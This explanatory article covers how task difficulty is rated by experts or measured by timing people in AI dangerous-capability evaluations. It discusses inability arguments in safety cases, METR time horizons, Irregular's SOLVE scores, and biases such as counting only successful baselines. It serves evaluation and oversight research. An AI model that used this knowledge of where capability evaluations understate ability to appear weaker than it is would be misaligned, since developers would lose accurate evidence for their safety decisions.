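# Expert-rated and measured difficulty of tasks in AI capability evaluations

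## What is task difficulty, and why does an inability argument depend on it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a layperson through making a biological weapon. These capability evaluations give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The meaning of the score depends on how hard the tasks are. Sometimes evaluators have watched people attempt the tasks and recorded how many succeeded and how long they took, which gives a measured difficulty. Often nobody has done this, and the tasks have a rated difficulty, which is someone's judgement expressed as a label, a score or an estimated time.

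Suppose a developer gives a new model forty hacking exercises. Each is a small computer system with a deliberate flaw, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw and retrieves a hidden string of text. A security specialist at the company has labelled all forty "suitable for beginners". The developer has decided that if the model solves fewer than twenty, it will judge that the model lacks the capability. The model solves six, and the developer concludes that it could not help a novice break into a real water company's network.

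That conclusion rests on an inability argument. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe this as the claim that a model is too weak to cause the harm, even if its developer removed every restriction on it. Such an argument can form the core of a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to British nuclear power in 1965. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch of a safety case for a current AI model on an inability argument, and they expect developers to consult experts about which capabilities should count as red lines.

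Clymer and colleagues break the argument into standard steps. Applied to the invented case, they run as follows.

1. Specialists list the ways in which a novice with unrestricted access to the model might break into the water company.
2. They choose exercises such that a model unable to do the exercises could not carry out any of those attacks.
3. The model fails the exercises, even after the developer has trained it on worked solutions.
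4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model stays this weak for as long as it is in use, despite later modifications.
6. The specialists are roughly as good at thinking of attacks as the people who might carry them out.

The attack on the water company is the target task, the harmful task that the argument is about. The exercises are proxy tasks, which stand in for it because testing a model on a real utility would be irresponsible. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) accept that proxies are unavoidable here, but they warn that results on a proxy do not always predict results on the target task. They recommend that researchers first show that a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks, and they suggest as an example that it should account for more than a quarter of the variation there, which is a low threshold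 if failure on the proxy is supposed to rule out a catastrophe.

The choice of exercises depends on an assumption about difficulty, because failing them rules out the attack only if they are no harder than the attack. If most professionals would in fact fail the specialist's "beginner" exercises, the model could fail thirty-four of them and still be very useful to a novice attacking a badly defended network. The pass mark depends on a similar assumption, since a score of twenty has to correspond to some level of human skill. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) says that setting the pass mark properly requires accurate knowledge of how different kinds of attacker perform unaided.

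Difficulty also matters for the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend. They describe it as the gap in difficulty between the hardest version of a task that the model can do and the dangerous task itself. To say how large that gap is, a developer needs a difficulty figure for both tasks, but it cannot run the dangerous one.

### Difficult for whom?

A task's difficulty is better understood as relative to a reference population than as a fixed property of the task. The reference population is the group of people for whom the difficulty figure is meant to hold, working under stated conditions (which tools, what access to the internet, how much time). For example, one of the forty exercises is a web page that mishandles a certain kind of input. The specialist who wrote it put the flaw there and can exploit it in four minutes. A novice, a person without training in the field, may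 not know that such flaws exist or what to search for, and may be no nearer to a solution after a weekend.

The gap can be large even among professionals. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had outside contractors fix problems in its own software that the software's maintainers had also fixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The comparison covers only four problems, and in one of them the contractor's work was not good enough to use. But METR's contractors are skilled engineers who mostly lacked familiarity with the particular code and its tools, and someone without any training would lack the engineering skills as well.

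The choice of population also affects how well human difficulty predicts what a model can do. An inability argument needs that prediction, because difficulty for people is the only scale on which both the exercises and the untestable attack can be placed. The prediction generally holds. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate of AI models fell steadily as the human time for a task rose, with the logarithm of that time accounting for about 83% of the variation. But individual tasks can depart a long way from the pattern. In the METR software problem that was simplest for its maintainers, the task was to write short comments in ten files. The maintainers took under five minutes and a contractor took an hour and a half, while the models failed in all 30 attempts. That failure is baffling given the maintainers' time but expected given the contractor's. Kwa and colleagues suggest,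 from this small sample, that a model's performance is closer to that of a person with little background in the project than to a maintainer's.

### Success rates, times and where the figures come from

Task difficulty can be measured by how many people succeed or by how long the successful ones take, and the two measures can rank tasks differently. Suppose ten people try an exercise that hides its text with an obscure cipher. One recognises the cipher and finishes in five minutes, and the other nine never finish. All ten then complete a second, tedious exercise in about eight hours. The cipher exercise is easier by a factor of nearly a hundred when measured by completion time, but much harder when measured by success rate. Success rate is often more informative for an argument about novices, because the argument claims that they can't do something, and completion times describe only the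 people who could. Evaluators still tend to quote times, which are easier to interpret and can range from seconds to weeks.

A figure for difficulty can come from any of four sources:

- *An expert rating.* People who know the field read the task and judge it, as the annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, did when they sorted each repair into a band such as "15 minutes to 1 hour".
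- *A competition record.* Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises taken from contests, lists the first-solve time of each, meaning the time that the fastest team needed; these run from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours.
- *A timed trial.* Evaluators recruit people, set conditions and record the results, which then serve as a human baseline.
- *An estimate by a model.* A language model reads the task and guesses the time, or a statistical method infers the difficulty from which AI systems succeed and which fail, as Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) do in *BRIDGE*.

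A single collection of tasks often mixes expert estimates with measured times. METR's current set of 228 software tasks is among the most carefully timed in the field, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate because no valid measured time was available.

### The success curve and the time horizon

Once each task has a human time, evaluators can summarise a model by the length of task that it manages. Kwa and colleagues do this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

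p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time a human takes to complete it. The model's time horizon, h, is the human time at which p is one half. The steepness β, which is always positive, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) equals one half at x = 0 and approaches 1 for large positive x and 0 for large negative x. The logarithms are natural. Evaluators know t for every task and observe whether the model succeeds, then choose the h and β that best fit the observations.

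A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 1 should succeed one time in five on a task that takes people four hours, because log 60 − log 240 = 4.09 − 5.48 = −1.39, and σ(−1.39) is 0.20. On a 15-minute task, the difference is +1.39 and the probability is 0.80. The model's 50% horizon is therefore an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve outside software, to mathematical puzzles.

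A horizon has all the limitations of the human times used to calculate it. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the human time at which a model's success rate, averaged over tasks of that length from a given collection, equals a chosen probability. With different tasks, or different people doing the timing, the same model would have a different horizon. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many school examinations, estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues instead fix difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time. This gives the result a readable unit, but it means the models' answers can't be used to correct an inaccurate time.

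Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of h to t matters, and the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Ten extra minutes double a ten-minute task but barely lengthen an eight-hour one, so it makes sense to treat the step from 10 minutes to 20 as equal to the step from 4 hours to 8. This is a convention, and it does not always fit the data. Nguyen and Fithian fitted METR's results with a curve that could take any rising shape, and found that difficulty for AI systems stayed nearly flat as human time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. They estimate that it is much easier for a model to advance from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

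The same reasoning applies to averaging several people's times. If three people solve an exercise in 10, 40 and 160 minutes, the ordinary mean is 70 minutes, and the slowest time dominates it. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, which is 40 minutes, four times the fastest time and a quarter of the slowest. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back gives the same answer. Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean because people's times for a task are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts the models' performance better than the ordinary mean.

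### Right order, wrong level

A set of ratings can be wrong in two separate ways. Here are five invented exercises, with the time people from the reference population took and the time an expert guessed they would take.

| Exercise | Measured time | Rated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| B | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| C | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| D | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| E | 20 hours | 5 hours |

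The expert has put the exercises in exactly the right order, so a rank correlation, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, would be 1. This property is called order agreement. But every rated time is only a quarter of the measured time. The average distance between ratings and measurements, regardless of ranking, is called the level error. Because times compare as ratios, it is natural to express this error as a factor, the geometric mean of rated time over measured time, which here is one quarter. Ratings can also have no level error but a badly wrong order, as they would if the expert had known all five times but swapped those of A and E.

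The order of the table's ratings is enough for some purposes, such as trying a model on easy exercises before hard ones. An inability argument also depends on the level being right. Suppose the model with the one-hour horizon attempts many exercises like these. It solves those like B half the time, and because the expert calls B a 15-minute exercise, the fitted horizon is 15 minutes. Compared with any attack whose length is estimated correctly, the model then looks four times weaker than it is. The test results would not reveal the mistake, because dividing every t by four also divides h by four, and the curve fits exactly as well as before.

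Statistical inference from the models' own results does not avoid this problem. The method of Liu and colleagues places tasks on a difficulty scale according to which models solve them, and human times account for 81% of the variation on that scale. But the scale has no units until the researchers tie it to known human times, and they use METR's. If METR's times were all too short by some factor, the method's predicted times for new tasks would be too short by the same factor.

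## How do experts rate the difficulty of evaluation tasks?

Evaluators have experts rate a task, instead of timing people on it, mainly because rating costs less. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which tests AI models for hacking ability, explains in *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) that it wanted a difficulty score that did not depend on people attempting every exercise, which is "very costly at scale". An expert can rate an exercise in the time it takes to understand it. But the rating depends on which of four formats the evaluator asks for: a label, a range of times, a number of hours, or a score assembled from separate obstacles.

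### Labels for levels of skill

The simplest format is an ordinal label, one of a few named levels in a fixed order. OpenAI has used such labels in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. For o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, OpenAI selected over 100 public hacking exercises, and its in-house cybersecurity expert judged whether each required high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skill. OpenAI also required every collegiate or professional exercise to involve at least two linked exploitation steps and to take more than copying a textbook example to solve. Applying that rule requires some knowledge of the solution, but OpenAI does not report whether the expert solved the exercises or read others' solutions. Most of the high-school exercises had to meet the rule too, so it does little to separate the levels, which depend mainly on one person's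 judgement.

With twelve attempts at each exercise, o3 solved 89% of the high-school exercises, 68% of the collegiate and 59% of the professional ones. The figures for o4-mini were 80%, 55% and 41%. On average, the order of the labels matches the order of difficulty for both models. OpenAI reports no results from pupils, students or professionals on the same exercises, so these figures don't show whether "professional" is the right name for the hardest group. The label still affected OpenAI's judgment that neither model had reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI applies extra safeguards. One of the two reasons it gave was that neither model did well enough on the professional-level exercises.

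By December 2025 the models had improved so much that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reported only the professional level. Since every exercise in the results has the same label, a reader can't tell whether the model fails on the hardest professional exercises or on a random selection. In the same card, expert ratings also affected how OpenAI scored CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. Its experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, so OpenAI reports the success rate for a single attempt to measure how consistently the model finds them.

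The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has labelled its hacking tasks with levels that include apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes expert-level tasks as "typically requiring over 10 years of experience", while another AISI summary of the same findings describes them as intended for experts with over ten years of experience. The first description implies that people with three years of experience should mostly fail these tasks, which only a trial with such people could confirm. The second states only whom the tasks were designed for. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. If the first description is right, the model does things that take people a decade to learn, but the second supports a much weaker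 conclusion because people with less experience might also succeed at these tasks.

### "Meant to be obscure"

In biology, the description of a question set sometimes includes a difficulty label for the whole set. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, wrote a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a field and seldom write down. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI describes the tacit-knowledge questions as "meant to be obscure to anyone not working in the field" and the troubleshooting questions as answerable only by people who have tried the laboratory procedure themselves.

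OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a median expert score of 57% on this test, and 80% for the experts' consensus answers. But the description is about the test's difficulty for outsiders, and the cards describe no trial in which outsiders took it. Outsiders may do better than the question writers expect, for example by eliminating implausible options. Their scores would matter to a developer worried about help for novices, because a model adds much less if novices can already answer the questions without it.

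The o1 card also includes 87 multiple-choice questions on radiological and nuclear topics, for which it gives no human score. One nuclear engineer, Jake Hecla, wrote all of them, and OpenAI says they require expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations. The o1 model scored 70%, but knowing that the questions require expert knowledge isn't enough to tell whether practising specialists would score higher or lower.

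Results on OpenAI's other biology tests suggest that a range this wide is realistic. For one test, OpenAI asked scientists to write questions about errors in procedures they had personally used, then gave the questions to 12 other experts with PhDs. The 80th-percentile expert score was 36.4% on this test and 63% on the tacit-knowledge test. Specialists wrote both tests to be hard for outsiders, so a difficulty label would not have revealed the gap. Part of the gap must come from the format, since one test required short written answers and the other was multiple choice.

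### Bands of time

Experts can rate a task's difficulty by choosing a time band, and their rating can later be checked by timing people on the task. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a collection of software repairs with a visual element, defines difficulty as the time that an experienced developer would need. Annotators chose among four bands, using stated assumptions about what the developer already knew at the start. Because they needed a long time to understand each repair before judging it, the researchers had them rate only 100 repairs, sampled in proportion to the number from each software project. The researchers expected annotators to disagree, so they assigned each repair's band by majority vote.

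Such a definition specifies a population and its starting conditions. For example, the annotators of SWE-bench Verified had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code, so their difficulty bands do not apply to someone new to it.

A band also hides differences between the tasks in it. The band from 15 minutes to 1 hour spans a factor of four. To fit a success curve, an evaluator needs a single time for each task, and a natural choice is the geometric midpoint, 30 minutes. For a model with a true horizon of 30 minutes and a steepness of 1, the curve then predicts a success rate of one half throughout the band, although the model would solve two-thirds of the 15-minute tasks and one-third of the one-hour tasks. These errors cancel if the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. But if most of them take about 55 minutes, the evaluator's estimate of the horizon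 will be only slightly over half the true value, even though every rater chose the right band. A top band with no upper limit is worse, because it has no midpoint and the evaluator has to make up a time.

The majority vote also removes information. A repair gets the same label whether two or all three of the annotators place it in the shortest band, although a dissenting vote may be the only sign of a hidden difficulty.

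### Estimates in hours

Time-horizon studies use a single figure for each task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses the time a cyber expert would need for each task in the institute's narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it used expert estimates, which it warns "could be over- or underestimates". The post does not describe what the estimators had read or tried beforehand.

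Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human baselines for these six. These tasks also matter most for the newest models. Even with a tight limit on how much text each model could process, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five.

METR's figures have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues had human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. The times are meant to represent people with expertise in the field but no prior knowledge of the particular task. The researchers based their estimates on quality-check runs, in which someone worked through the task without the strict conditions of a baseline, and on baseline times for similar tasks. These estimates are close to loose measurements. Their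 likely flaw is that the person checking a task may know more about it than an outside contractor would, and so finish sooner.

By January 2026 METR had enlarged the collection, and it relied even more on estimates of human time for the long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only 5 of them have measured times, down from 6. The update also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks.

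When most of the estimates are for long tasks, errors in them affect strong models more than weak ones. Suppose the times for tasks under eight hours are accurate, but the estimates for longer tasks are half of what people would need. A weak model rarely solves long tasks, so its measured horizon would be roughly right. A strong model's horizon depends on the long tasks, so the measured value could be as little as half the true one. Progress from the weak model to the strong one would then look slower than it was.

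For even longer tasks, an estimate may be the only figure available. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The abstract of AISI's March 2026 paper on the network, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates that the attack would take a human expert 14 hours. A month later, AISI estimated 20 hours. The difference is modest compared with the variation among real people, but a reader who sees only "20 hours" may well mistake it for a measurement.

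### Scoring each obstacle

Irregular's scheme, SOLVE, replaces one overall judgement with many small ones. The rater scores an exercise from 0 to 10 on each of four components:

- how hard the program's code is to read and analyse;
- how hard the vulnerability is to discover;
- how hard it is to build a working exploit once the vulnerability is known;
- how much specialist knowledge, for example of cryptography, the solver needs.

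Most of the components break down into narrower questions, such as how much code there is or how many classes of bug the exercise combines. A formula then merges the four component scores. It is a variation on a smooth maximum, a function that stays close to its largest input, so the overall score mostly reflects the worst obstacle. For example, a textbook smooth maximum, the logarithm of e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d, gives 6.02 for component scores of 6, 1, 1 and 1, and 7.39 for four scores of 6. Addition would give 9 and 24. The choice makes sense if a solver who can't get past the worst obstacle gains nothing from the others being easy, but it gives little weight to the work of overcoming several moderate obstacles in a row.

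Irregular wanted the score to depend only on the exercise, regardless of who attempts it. But readers can't interpret a score of 5 on its own, so the company also suggests how to interpret the scale, and that interpretation again requires reference to a population.

| Score | Label | Who should be able to solve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced security researcher |
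| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert security researcher |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top security research skills |

Irregular checked SOLVE on 16 exercises from a 2023 Australian hacking contest, DownUnderCTF, for which 2,073 teams registered. SOLVE's scores accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of teams that solved each exercise, and 72% for the logarithm of the first-solve time. These are strong results, given that the two contest measures account for only 88% of the variation in each other. But the sample is small, Irregular chose and scored the exercises itself, and a few were clear outliers. Irregular describes SOLVE's predictions as comparable to the contest's own difficulty labels. SOLVE takes more work than assigning a label, but it also describes where the difficulty lies.

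The check also supports the order of the scores more than their absolute levels. More teams failed the exercises with higher scores, but this can't show that a newcomer would solve an exercise rated 3.5, because the contest results don't separate newcomers from veterans. Irregular acknowledges this gap and calls for extensive comparison with people of different backgrounds and levels of expertise. It also expects that experts may score the same exercise differently.

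Irregular already uses the scores to describe models. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's private hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. The tasks stayed fixed, so a wrong rating could not have produced that rise, but the claim that these tasks require advanced or expert-level skill does depend on the ratings. In 2026 the company extended the scheme to whole operations, adding scores for reconnaissance, stealth, planning and the manipulation of people. *Introducing SOLVE+* warns that the combined score may mislead, because exercises with similar totals can require quite different abilities, and recommends looking at the separate scores.

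### Reading the solution and attempting the task

A SOLVE rater has to know what the bugs are and how the author meant people to exploit them. Irregular considers this essential and excludes any exercise whose flaw is unknown to the rater. This knowledge helps because a rater who has not seen the solution may overlook the hardest step. But a written solution contains only the path that worked, so the rater can judge how hard the steps are to carry out but has to imagine how hard they were to find. Someone attempting the exercise also has to reject an unknown number of paths that don't work, and may spend most of the time doing so.

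An experiment with models gives some idea of how large that second part can be. OpenAI built a simulated network for a small online shop and tested o3 and o4-mini on it in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan of the attack, and with part of the code that carries it out. The attack used known techniques, and OpenAI expected a model to have some success with each one in isolation. No model completed the attack unaided or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini completed it fairly reliably once they had the code. OpenAI attributes the difficulty partly to the model not knowing in advance where the weaknesses are. This is only rough evidence about human raters, because the experiment tested models and the code also spared them some of the execution. Still, an expert who rated this scenario after seeing the finished attack would be rating something close to the easiest version.

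*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands, accepts difficulty for a human expert as a reasonable starting point. It then advises task writers to run capable models on the task and examine the failures, which often show that a task they thought was hard is easy, or the reverse. This is sensible advice for building a demanding test, but it doesn't help an inability argument, where the difficulty figure is meant to help interpret a model's failure and so can't itself be based on models failing.

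## How is difficulty measured by timing people, and what can go wrong?

A timed trial measures a task's difficulty by recording how long people take to do it, rather than relying on an expert's guess. METR's trials are worth examining closely because METR has published its procedure and several faults in it.

### METR's procedure

METR hires contractors, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the same tasks as the AI models. METR's undated advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour for remote work and required no formal credentials. Applicants instead completed a paid sample task, which METR expected to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that most of the baseliners in METR's original study had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and that they averaged about five years of relevant experience.

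Most of the study's tasks that take longer than a minute come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR times people on these tasks as follows.

1. The baseliner works on the same software platform as the AI models, generally with the same instructions and tools.
2. The baseliner may search the internet but may not use a language model. The clock stops during breaks.
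3. The platform records the screen and sound, so that METR can check for cheating.
4. A program scores the result against a target, and METR holds the models to the same target.
5. METR pays one bonus for success and another for being the fastest.
6. METR discards failed attempts and those that broke the rules, and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times.

METR changes the procedure for very short and very long tasks. Its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each time, which is too much error for a task that takes two seconds. METR therefore built a web page to time its own employees on 66 very short tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password.

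For seven long research-engineering tasks, METR fixed the working time at eight hours and measured how high experts could score. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, reports 71 attempts by 61 experts. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution. Kwa and colleagues then rated each task at eight hours and set the models' target at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Because METR chose the eight hours in advance, the rating is not evidence of how long the work takes. The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised the target.

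Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person. On the HCAST tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes, an average of just under four for each of the 76 tasks where METR timed people instead of estimating how long the task would take.

### Counting only the successes

Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four baseliners try a task. One finishes in 2 hours, another finishes in 8, and the other two are still stuck when they stop at 8 hours. If only the successes count, the task's measured time is their geometric mean, √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Even if the two who failed had been moments from finishing, the geometric mean of all four times would be about 5.7 hours. If each had needed 16 hours in total, it would be 8 hours, twice the measured time.

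Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which makes models look weaker than they are. They expect it to be worst on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and they are less confident in the times for those tasks.

A time limit makes the problem worse. METR's study paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, distrusts the measured times partly because METR mostly stopped people at eight hours and averaged only the successful runs. If every attempt stops at eight hours, no measured time can be longer, however hard the task is.

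A simple model gives a sense of the size of the error. Assume that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve, with a typical time m and a spread s, and that everyone stops at a limit c. The geometric mean of the successful times is then

m × exp(−s × φ(z)/Φ(z)), where z = log(c/m)/s.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the share of people who finish. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates a spread of 0.78 from tasks that several people completed. With that spread and an eight-hour limit, a task that typically takes 8 hours gets a measured time of 4.3 hours. Doubling the typical time to 16 hours raises the measured time by only about a fifth, to 5.2 hours, although fewer than one person in five finishes the task. The true error is probably larger, because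 METR estimated the spread from successful attempts only.

METR had two reasons for using only the successes. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time would have required many more attempts at each task. Many people also failed for reasons that Kwa and colleagues considered irrelevant to AI models, such as lacking the expertise for the task or giving up without a clear reason, perhaps from boredom or an interruption. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) considers using survival analysis, which would treat a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. This would lengthen the measured times, but METR did not use it because so many failures seemed irrelevant.

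That is a reasonable defence for a study of progress in AI. It is much weaker for an inability argument about novices, because lack of expertise is the main reason a task is hard for a novice.

### Paying people to give up

Some of the failures came from the way METR paid people. Its advertisement offered a success bonus of $50 for each hour that baseliners took on average to finish the task, and the fastest person earned another $100 for each of those hours. A baseliner who is stuck and sees almost no chance of solving a task can expect to earn only the base rate of $100 an hour by continuing. Switching to a four-hour task with an 80% chance of success brings expected pay of $400 plus 0.8 × $200, or $140 an hour, even without the speed bonus. Kwa and colleagues confirm that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early to move on to tasks with better expected earnings.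 When METR staff reviewed recordings, they saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities.

Early quitting makes it harder to correct the measured times later. An eight-hour attempt that fails shows that the task is long, at least for that person, while an attempt abandoned after 20 minutes shows only that the task takes more than 20 minutes. To measure a success rate properly, an evaluator would have to pay people enough to keep working when they expect to fail.

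The effect is visible in the baseliners' own time horizon, the task length at which half of the human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated it with the method they use for models and got around 1.5 hours. One might expect about eight hours, since the baseliners could earn pay for up to that long. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low because of the incentives.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with people's actual success rates, even when the data are imperfect, reflects progress towards human-level ability better than using a success rate that stays fixed however long the tasks become. A model with a one-hour horizon seems far below a professional with a working day available, but it is close to what METR's contractors achieved under METR's rules. A developer making an inability argument should at least report the comparison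 with the contractors, because it is less reassuring. But the contractors' 1.5-hour horizon is not a good estimate of what skilled people can do when they have a strong reason to succeed, as an attacker might.

### Whose time?

A measured time also depends on whom the evaluator recruits. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. The contractors had trouble with tools and statistical methods that the AI models knew, while the models had trouble with the wider context of the project. A contractor and a model can therefore both do badly on a task for different reasons, which limits how well the contractor's time predicts the model's success.

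Kwa and colleagues at METR say that its times for long tasks may be too short, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the times probably overestimate how long a human expert would take. Both can be right, because the times can be too short for baseliners as a group, which includes those who failed, and too long for a professional who does similar work every day and already knows the project. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

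Unlike missing context, skill shortens the measured times. METR's baseliners are probably much better than the average software engineer, though the best engineers would be faster still. METR did not test novices, and neither comparison can be used to convert these times into novice times.

Measured times also include work that has little to do with a task's difficulty. Staff at METR watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information they needed, such as how to redirect network traffic from one machine to another. This extra time may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes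 of human time, although they did not test that explanation.

For realistic tasks, someone has to judge whether the result is good enough, and the choice of grader matters. METR had people grade the repairs to its software on a scale from 0 to 1, as they would review a colleague's work. Maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 88–91%, but contractors' grades at only 50–60%. Unreliable graders will reject some successes and accept some failures, so a trial's success rate can be wrong even if every time is recorded exactly.

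### How many attempts are enough?

Skilled people's times for the same task vary a lot. METR defines a task's true length as the typical time of people who complete it, and estimates that 80% of single successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of that length. For expert estimates, the factor is four. So timing one successful attempt is only slightly more accurate than asking an expert for an estimate, at least on the tasks where METR had both.

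Averaging several attempts reduces this random error. With METR's spread of 0.78, the geometric mean of n successes has an 80% chance of being within a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78/√n) of the true length. The formula uses 1.28 because 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean.

| Successful attempts | 80% chance of being within a factor of |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
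| 4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.25 |

Four successes, roughly METR's average on the HCAST tasks it timed, are enough to distinguish a one-hour task from a four-hour task, but not from a 90-minute one. Twenty successes would give a much more precise estimate but cost five times as much. More attempts would not correct any of the biases described above, because the sample would still include only contractors who succeeded.

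The choice of average matters less. According to METR, using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%, which is small compared with how much times vary from person to person.

Random error can also bias the longest recorded times upward. Suppose many tasks truly take six hours, but their recorded times vary by a factor of two or three in either direction. A few will appear to take 15 hours. If few tasks in the collection really take that long, most of the longest recorded times will be too high. METR expects that most of its longest tasks are overestimated for this reason, which would make the strongest models look more capable than they are.

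METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more random error to the times, recalculating the horizons, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

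The times for long tasks may be too short because METR ignores failed attempts, or too long because the highest figures in noisy data tend to be overestimates. METR's analysis of random error did not account for failed attempts, so it is unclear whether the times are too short or too long overall. Neither problem should much affect METR's headline result, the rate at which horizons grow, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. The problems matter more for an inability argument, because it depends on how capable one particular model is.

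### Long tasks

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated human times. Having more long tasks than before made the results look more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval was previously 110 minutes to over 21 hours and is now 170 minutes to about 12 hours. But METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, and treats the human times as exact, so the narrower interval doesn't account for possible errors in the 26 estimates.

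Timing people on those 26 tasks would be expensive. If half of the attempts succeeded, an evaluator would need about eight attempts to get four successes. At eight hours per attempt, each task would take 64 hours and all 26 would take 1,664 hours, or about $166,000 at the advertised base rate. The real cost would be higher, because some of the tasks are much longer than eight hours and METR also pays bonuses. Thomas Kwa wrote in a reply to abstractapplic that METR had already spent over $150,000 and had made the fewest tasks it could while keeping the error acceptable. In its January note, METR also describes building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive".

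The need for long tasks has grown. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. METR now warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. Timing people on tasks that take several weeks would cost much more, and few skilled people would agree to work that long without their usual AI tools.

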